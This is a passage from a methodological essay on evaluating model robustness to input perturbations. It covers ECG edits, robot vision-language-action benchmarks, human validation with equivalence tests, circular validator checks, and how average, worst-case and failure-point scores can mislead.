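Suppose the request is to lengthen the interval from the P wave to the QRS complex by 40 milliseconds. If the interval grows by 46 milliseconds and the QRS complex widens from 95 to 99, the target error is 6 milliseconds and the drift is 4. The program accepts the edit only if every error is within its tolerance. *LVCG* (2026) uses similar measurements to judge reconstructed ECGs, because the average error in the waveform doesn't show whether the reconstruction preserved the intervals.

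Over 10,000 edits, the average error was 7.7 milliseconds for the P-to-QRS interval, 4.6 milliseconds for the width of the QRS complex and 2.1 beats per minute for the heart rate. All were within the study's limits, but some of those limits are loose. The study allowed an average error of up to 30 milliseconds in QRS width, enough to turn a normal width of 100 milliseconds into 130, which suggests a conduction block. The measured errors were smaller, but they could still move a reading across a diagnostic threshold if it was already close to one.

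The errors are also oddly similar in size. For the interval between beats, the mean absolute error is 15.28 milliseconds and the root-mean-square error is 15.36, so almost every edit missed by about the same amount. If the errors were bell-shaped, the root-mean-square error would be about 25% larger than the mean absolute error. The exact values therefore deserve some caution.

Two physicians reviewed 240 of the examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings were 0.82 for reaching the target, 0.79 for preserving other features and 0.86 for the overall shape of the waves. So edits whose average measurements look accurate can still contain faults that a doctor notices. For reaching the target, heart-rate edits scored 0.85 and beat-interval edits scored 0.78, although rate and interval are two ways of expressing the same quantity. With 40 examples of each, that gap could easily be chance.

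Doctors' measurements have errors too. In *On-device Computation of Single-lead ECG Parameters for Real-time Remote Cardiac Health Assessment* (2025), two doctors' measurements correlated at 0.94 for the interval from QRS to the end of the T wave, but at only 0.50 for the width of the QRS complex. A program's QRS widths correlated at 0.31 with one doctor's and 0.81 with the other's, so how accurate the program looks depends on which doctor is the reference. Correlation somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because QRS width varies little between people and small errors can hide the differences.

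### When physics supplies the answer

For some sensor readings, the direction of an effect is known in advance. If an anaesthetist raises a ventilator's rate, the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath should fall. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (Syed, 2026) tests 12 statistical methods against 29 such relations, known from physics, pharmacology or clinical practice, using records from 3,442 operations.

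One perturbation replaces each patient's record of drug and ventilator settings with another patient's. The swapped settings can't have affected the patient, so the correct answer is always "no effect" and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Before any correction, six of the methods still produced an average of 11 to 18 significant effects out of 19 to 29 estimates.

On the real records, some methods got the direction of the ventilator rate's effect on carbon dioxide wrong, even after correction. Clinicians raise the rate when carbon dioxide is high, so the two can rise together even though a higher rate lowers carbon dioxide. An evaluator who learned the correct response from recorded data alone could build that mistake into the oracle.

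### Moving a cup by three centimetres

A robot provides another standard for whether an image change matters, because an evaluator can run the movement it chooses and see what happens. Suppose a robot is picking up a cup, and an overhead camera shows a square metre of table in 224 by 224 pixels, so that each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres. Dimming the lights changes every pixel, but the same movement is still correct. Moving a 7-centimetre-wide cup by 3 centimetres changes only about 200 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.4%. But if the gripper opens to 8 centimetres, it has 5 millimetres to spare on each side, so repeating the old movement could drive a finger into the cup.

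Two scenes can count as equivalent for a robot if the same movement succeeds in both. Small changes that each preserve this equivalence can still break it when combined. For example, a movement that reaches a cup may still work after the cup moves 4 millimetres, but not after it moves another 4. A more informative semantic distance would be how far the target of the robot's hand has to move.

Researchers test this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm in which a program checks whether the arm achieved the goal. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the target objects and found excessive invariance, with the arm often reaching for the place where the object had been during training. Success rates for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement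 exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and the rate for the stronger π0.5 did so at roughly 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

Adding clutter is the opposite test, since the correct movement usually stays the same. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that extra objects barely affected several models, while moving the target sharply reduced success. Their main results combine both changes under "layout", where UniVLA's success rate falls from 95.2% to 34.3%. A reader who saw only the combined result might blame distraction for a failure that mostly came from reaching for the wrong place.

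Newer models do better, but unevenly. The model in *Beyond Which* (2026) succeeds on 98.9% of the original LIBERO tasks, 88.2% of LIBERO-Plus and 62.2% of LIBERO-PRO.

### Severity for a robot's camera

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, test robots with 16 types of visual perturbation and grade most of them from 0 to 1, using a different formula for each family:

- For noise and colour changes, severity is the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the original image.
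- For occlusion, it is the share of the image that is covered.
- For shifts and rotations, it is the size of the movement divided by the largest one allowed.

Equal scores may not represent equally severe changes across different families of perturbations, as with the severity levels in ImageNet-C. Severity can vary even within one family, since covering a fifth of the image may hide only an empty wall or may hide the cup the robot needs.

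The chosen severity can determine the result. Before any extra training, OpenVLA succeeded in 65.5% of attempts with Gaussian noise at an intermediate setting. In a separate comparison, where the noise had a standard deviation of about 70 levels out of 255, it succeeded in 0.8%. It would be fair to call the model robust to Gaussian noise based on the first result, but clearly not based on the second.

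Four of the 16 types, called dynamic artifacts, have no severity scale. Their noise changes from frame to frame, and Xie and colleagues argue that no single frame determines its severity. Flicker can vary in both strength and speed, so there is no obvious way to rank strong, slow flicker against weak, fast flicker. An evaluator could still rank flicker by strength if its speed were kept constant. Xie and colleagues instead test these types at one intermediate setting and leave them out of the graded training. OpenVLA succeeded in 72.5% of attempts with flickering Gaussian noise, slightly more than the 70.3% without any noise, so this setting was probably too easy to reveal much.

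*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 perturbations at three severities to seven models. One perturbation, motion blur, spreads each point over 5, 9 or 15 pixels. OpenVLA-OFT keeps 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its normal success rate at these three levels, while TBD-VLA stays near 68% at all of them. Because TBD-VLA's loss hardly changes when the blur triples, it may have another cause, such as a difference in how the benchmark runs its perturbed trials. Running those trials with the blur set to zero would show whether the loss occurs without blur.

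Even when a perturbation has a clear numerical scale, higher levels may not be harder. Chen and colleagues also withhold readings of the robot arm's own position. At the mildest level, they replace 10% of the readings with the previous value. At the next two levels, they replace 50% and then 100% with zeros. Three models almost always fail at the strongest level, while the other four perform about the same or slightly better. A reading that is always zero may be easier to ignore than one that keeps switching between zero and the true value.

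Strong blur raises the same question about the oracle as thick fog over a traffic light. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that its model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus falls from 90.5% at the lowest difficulty level to 56.3% at the highest, and that severe blur completely erases object outlines. The simulator still has the cup's exact position, so it can check whether the robot reached the goal even when the camera shows very little. But this check gives the same score to a robot that stops because it can't find the cup and one that knocks it over.

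## Checking a perturbation family and reading the score it gives

A failure rate is informative about a model only if the changed inputs still have the answers the evaluator assumed. People have to look at some of these inputs, because no distance can detect every changed answer automatically. One that did would already be a perfect classifier. A proper check has five steps.

1. State the task and what must stay fixed.
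2. Sample changed inputs across every type and severity, and add some unchanged ones.
3. Have people do the task on both, without knowing which are which.
4. Test whether their answers are equivalent within a margin chosen in advance.
5. Report every exclusion and how often people disagreed.

### What has to stay fixed

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, 2026) start from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", add other objects or a new setting, and generate a picture from the new caption. They then use an object detector to check that the dragonfly is still there. But if the new caption adds a hot-air balloon, "balloon" is also a correct answer even when the dragonfly is present, and a classifier that must name one category could reasonably choose it.

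*It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) calls its crops label-preserving by construction, because a crop that still contains the evidence can't change the answer. That is true by definition, but an automatic rule chooses the crops and could cut off the evidence. The study includes a control that deliberately removes the evidence, which tests whether the model uses it but doesn't show that the ordinary crops kept it.

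### Sampling across types and severities

A small sample can miss a lot of invalid inputs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) screens 20 changed pictures for each type of change and dataset, and finds no lost labels. If a share r of the pictures had lost their label, a sample of 20 would miss all of them with probability (1 − r)²⁰, which is 5% when r is 14%. With a sample of 200, the probability is 5% when r is 1.5%.

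Pooling the perturbation types gives a bigger sample, but it can hide one bad type among several good ones. Faults can also be common, as the hand check in *Would you still call this Dax?* showed. Some edits meant to remove a part also added one elsewhere.

Some changes have no effect on the input, such as the two-degree rotation in the 2026 screening study, which left every picture in a collection of eye scans unchanged. If the scans were 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size for that collection, the rotation would move even a corner pixel by less than half a pixel in each direction, and rounding would return it to its original position. Including such a change in the average makes every model look more stable.

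### Asking people who don't know what changed

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. Three annotators saw all 452 originals and 452 edits in shuffled order and answered the same question that the models would get, which was whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. They were right on 100% of the originals and 97.6% of the edits.

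These figures are high partly because an item went back for re-editing if at least two annotators got it wrong or found the editing too obvious. The majority therefore had to be right on every item in the final set. The share of items that went back at least once, 21 of 452 (4.6%), is more useful for judging the editing method. The blinding was also imperfect, because each annotator saw both versions of every photograph and the edited versions showed more traces of editing (2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.4 for the originals).

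Borji's design for a larger human study avoids some of these problems. No participant sees the same picture at two severities, participants can answer "cannot tell", and unaltered pictures serve as attention checks. The design also compares the special changes with random noise of the same Euclidean length, to test whether they do more than degrade the picture.

Altering an item can make its question unanswerable or change the correct answer, so *INFACT* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, checks for each problem separately. For each type of change, three annotators judged whether each of 200 altered items was still answerable, then chose an answer. At least 98.5% of the items were answerable, and the majority chose the original answer for at least 99.5% of those. Even if both minimums came from the same type of change, about 98% of its items would still be answerable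 and have the same answer.

A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. In *EditInspector* (2025), at least two of the three annotators agreed on the accuracy of about 95% of edits, but all three agreed on only 42% to 57% of edits, depending on the question.

The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, added irrelevant cues, such as a sticker or a watermark, to edited pictures and asked people whether the cue changed the edit. One cue failed on 2 of 30 pictures if only "yes" counts as a failure, and on 11 if "slightly" also counts.

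### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose 100 people each label an original picture and 95 are right, while 100 others each label a changed version and 90 are right. The difference is not significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.18). But the 90% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy runs from −1 to 11 percentage points, so the change could have led one person in ten to give a wrong answer who would otherwise have been right.

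An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and tests two hypotheses:

- The true difference is Δ or more.
- The true difference is −Δ or less.

If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. With a margin of five points, the panel above fails, but a panel with 2,000 people in each group and scores of 95% and 94% passes, because its interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points. The ordinary test doesn't distinguish the two panels, because it finds no significant difference in either.

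*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives a similar example with heart rates. Two small groups don't differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data don't rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute.

A smaller panel tends to widen the human-tolerated range under Hu and colleagues' test, but it would narrow the range under an equivalence test, because the interval becomes too wide to fit inside the equivalence margin.

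The margin is a matter of judgment. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. In a perturbation test, that effect depends on the model's expected failure rate. If a model changes its answer on 8% of inputs, a margin of five percentage points is too loose, because lost labels could account for most of the changes.

### The protected exercise images

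*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) altered 300 exercise images by up to 16 levels out of 255 to mislead AI models but not students. Three annotators each compared every altered image with its original, without knowing which was which, and judged whether both contained the same answerable content. Of the 900 judgements, 92.8% were "same", 5.2% "unsure" and 2.1% "different".

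Among decisive judgements, 97.8% were "same". This excludes unsure answers, which are the most likely to come from images that had become hard to read. Counting them as failures lowers the figure to 92.8%. The share of judgements excluded also varied between the three question collections, with 8% for one and about 2% for another.

SSIM drops sharply when faint noise is added to a plain background, even though a person would still see the background as plain. Such backgrounds are common in diagrams, so the average SSIM of 0.580 may not mean the serious damage it would normally suggest. In a uniform patch, the original has no variance and the covariance is zero, so the second part of the formula reduces to b/(σ₂² + b). With the usual b of about 58.5 and this study's average noise of 12.7 levels, the patch scores 58.5/(161 + 58.5), or 0.27.

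This comparison differs slightly from the real task because a student gets only the altered image, while the annotators could use the original to make out an unclear label. A second check was closer to the real task. Five researchers with teaching experience estimated how likely students were to choose each answer. Each saw either the original or the altered version of a question, never both, and didn't know which it was. The outcome was the estimated chance that a student would choose the wrong answer that the alteration was meant to make AI models choose.

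The estimates were 2.75 percentage points higher for the altered images, with a 90% interval from 1.58 to 3.92. The interval is inside the five-point margin Braun and colleagues had fixed beforehand, so the versions count as equivalent. But it also excludes zero, so the difference was detectable. Tomek and colleagues describe this combination as a real effect that may be too small to matter.

An average can't show that every image was safe. If the estimate rose by 55 points on one question in 20 and stayed the same on the others, the average would also rise by 2.75 points. The test also relies on teachers' estimates of what students would do, so students' own answers would be better evidence.

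### When the check shares the model's blind spots

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edited one property of a picture, such as an object's colour, to study how two vision-language models work internally. To show that their edits preserved the rest of the picture better than noise or masking did, they compared the picture's embeddings before and after editing. The average cosine similarity was 0.917 for colour questions, 0.897 for indoor objects and 0.854 for actions, higher than for the other methods. But the embeddings came from LLaVA's image encoder, and LLaVA was one of the two models they tested.

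This check is circular. Suppose a model's answer to a picture x is h(e(x)), where e is its encoder. If an edit removes a bicycle's handlebar and the encoder doesn't detect it, then e(x′) = e(x), so the similarity is 1 and the answer stays the same. An evaluator who used this similarity to select "unchanged" pictures would mistake the model's failure to detect the edit for stability. The opposite error can occur if faint noise changes the encoding a lot. The check then indicates a large change in meaning, and the evaluator would wrongly treat a changed answer as justified.

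Wang and colleagues also inspected the edits by hand and removed about 10% of them, which is better evidence that the edits worked. They then kept only the cases where the model answered the original correctly and changed its answer after the edit. This selection suits a study of which parts of a model drive its answers, but the remaining cases can't be used to estimate how often edits change those answers.

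Using a different encoder removes the exact circularity, but different models can miss the same changes. In the missing-part test, nine models released in 2026 each recognised that the part was gone in only 40% to 70% of the edits. All nine missed it in 73 of the 452 edits, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case on average. A second model's agreement with the first may therefore add little evidence.

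This matters when a test uses a model to judge whether altered inputs keep their labels. In the screening study with 20 pictures per type, a vision-language model assigned the original category to all 420 pictures, including 60 unaltered ones. The changes were mild, so its answers may well be right. But the check contained no pictures that had lost their label, so it can't show whether the model would have detected one.

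Object detectors also pass many invalid pictures. In the dragonfly study, the detector's decisions matched people's judgments on 521 of 699 pictures. The detector rejected 99 pictures that did show the object and passed 79 that didn't. It passed at most 521 + 79 = 600 pictures, so at least 13% of those it passed lacked the object. Sivakumar and colleagues then keep the passed pictures that are hardest for a classifier. A picture without a dragonfly is very hard to classify as one, so the final test may contain a higher share of invalid pictures. These probably don't account for the whole accuracy drop of about 45%, but they make its size hard to interpret.

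Older automatic checks tested only whether an input resembled the training data. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) found that these checks matched people's judgements of validity 78% of the time. For one generator, the checks rejected nearly two thirds of the inputs although people had accepted them. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left out such checks because they don't test whether an input kept its label, and had two people judge each image instead.

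Huang and colleagues test their three model validators before relying on them. They measure how often each validator raises a false alarm on unchanged pictures, and how often it catches real damage in pictures where they have partly undone or blurred the edit. One of the validators comes from a model family that isn't among the judges they study.

With both rates, an evaluator can correct the validator's count. If it passes a share a of valid inputs, a share b of invalid ones and a share P of the whole test, the share of invalid inputs is

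r = (a − P)/(a − b)

For a = 98%, b = 30% and P = 95%, this gives 3/68, or 4.4%. The correction works only if the deliberate damage resembles the damage that occurs in the test, so people should also judge random samples of both the inputs the validator passed and those it rejected.

### What invalid items do to a failure rate

Suppose a test has 100 changed inputs, and the model changes its answer on eight. Five of the 100 are invalid because their original label no longer applies. The model failed on three valid inputs if all five invalid ones are among the eight, and on eight if none are. The failure rate on valid inputs is therefore between 3/95 (3.2%) and 8/95 (8.4%).

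In general, if m of n inputs are invalid and the model changes its answer on k of them (with k no larger than n − m), the rate lies between

max(0, k − m)/(n − m) and k/(n − m)

With 18 invalid inputs instead of five, the range is 0% to 9.8%, and the eight changes no longer prove that the model failed. Getting an exact figure requires recording which inputs are invalid, not just how many.

Invalid inputs also favour models that ignore changes in meaning, as the table shows for three models on the test with five invalid inputs.

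| Model | Changed answers on 95 valid inputs | Changed answers on 5 invalid inputs | Reported failure rate | Rate on valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8% | 3.2% |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5% | 5.3% |
| C (never changes its answer) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Model A is more stable than B when the correct answer stays the same, and it changes its answer when the old one is no longer right. B still ranks higher by the reported rate. Removing the invalid inputs puts A ahead of B, but C keeps its perfect score, so the evaluator also needs inputs whose correct answer has changed.

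The missing-part test averages a model's accuracy on originals and its accuracy on edits. A model that always reports the part as visible gets 100% on originals and 0% on edits, an average of 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol gets 99.8% and 46.9%, an average of 73.3%, which is closer to that 50% than to the annotators' 98.8%.

### Changes that happen without a perturbation

Some models give different answers when they receive the same input twice. When Luo and colleagues reran their test on the same pictures, the two runs agreed on whether the part was missing for 77% to 95% of the edits, depending on the model. No model's overall accuracy changed by more than four points, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the inconsistency.

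Evaluators need to run each model more than once on unchanged inputs to see how much its scores vary anyway. Huang and colleagues asked five AI judges to rate edited pictures from 1 to 10. Telling the Gemini judge which model had supposedly made the edit moved its instruction-following ratings by 1.78 points on average, but they moved by 1.75 points in a control with no change. Adding a small sticker moved the Kimi judge's instruction-following ratings by 1.05 points, compared with 0.27 in the control. The sticker result is much better evidence of an effect, even though the shift is smaller, because it is well above the control.

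### Average, worst case and failure point

Suppose an evaluator makes m valid changes to an input x, all of which preserve its label. Let F_i(x) be 1 if the model wrongly changes its answer on version i, and 0 otherwise. For an ordered series of severities s, write F_s(x) in the same way. Three common scores are

average(x) = (F₁(x) + … + F_m(x))/m

worst case(x) = max over i of F_i(x)

failure point(x) = the lowest s for which F_s(x) = 1

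The average measures how often a change from this particular mix causes a failure. The worst case shows whether any change in the set causes one, and the failure point is how much of one type of change the model can withstand.

*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines the first two for a model that outputs probabilities. It replaces F with a measure of how far the whole output distribution moves, and takes either the expected or the largest value of that measure over the allowed changes. The expected value can be far below the largest.

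Suppose we test two models on 100 pictures, each at five levels of fog. Model D fails on every picture at level 5 and on none at the other levels. Model E fails on the same 20 pictures at every level.

| Score | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all versions | 20% | 20% |
| Pictures with at least one failure | 100% | 20% |
| Failure point | Level 5 for every picture | Level 1 for 20 pictures, none for 80 |

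D is the better choice where thick fog never occurs, and E is better where it is common. The average can't guide that choice. Model rankings also changed with severity in Dünkel and colleagues' generated weather. For the 80 pictures on which E never fails, the failure point is "above 5", and recording it as 5 would understate E's robustness. A failure point can also mislead when a model fails at level 2 and recovers at level 3, so the evaluator should still test the levels above the first failure.

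A worst-case score depends on how many perturbed versions of each input the evaluator tries and how it chooses them. If each version has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, trying one version per input finds a failure on 1% of inputs, and trying 15 finds one on about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Two models' scores are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same number of tries and the same search method for both.

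The same arithmetic applies to invalid versions. If the original label no longer fits 1% of versions, about 14% of inputs will have at least one invalid version among 15, and a model that correctly changes its answer on that version is marked as failing the whole input. A perturbation family with few enough invalid versions for an average score may therefore have far too many for a worst-case score. Random variation between runs adds up in the same way.

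### Dividing by the input distance

A single measure of sensitivity, the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change, depends on the scale of the input distance, which is often arbitrary. For example, a distance d and its square root fit forced-choice votes equally well, and researchers use LPIPS both with and without the square root.

The table compares two models on a small change with d = 0.2 and a large one with d = 0.5. Model F's output moves by 0.1 for the small change and 0.6 for the large one, and model G's moves by 0.2 and 0.4.

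| | F, small change | F, large change | F, average | G, small change | G, large change | G, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change divided by d | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Output change divided by √d | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

With d, G is the more sensitive model on average, and it is more sensitive to the small change than to the large one. Replacing d with √d reverses both conclusions, even though the pictures and the models' outputs stay the same.

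Multiplying every distance by the same constant does less harm, because it divides all the ratios by that constant and keeps their order. But it makes any fixed limit on the ratio, such as requiring it to stay below 1, meaningless. Such votes also can't rule out a constant that differs from picture to picture, and in that case comparisons between pictures fail as well.

Some comparisons give the same result under any rescaling that keeps the order of the input distances. For any one change, the ratio divides both models' output movements by the same input distance, so G remains more sensitive to the small change and F to the large one. If one change has a smaller input distance than another but moves the output more, its ratio is larger on every such scale. The order of two failure points along one series of changes also stays the same, but the order of two average failure distances may not.

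For each type of change, an evaluator can avoid the division by plotting the model's failure rate and the share of people who changed their answer on the same severity axis. Stretching that axis moves both curves together, so it can't change which is higher at any setting.
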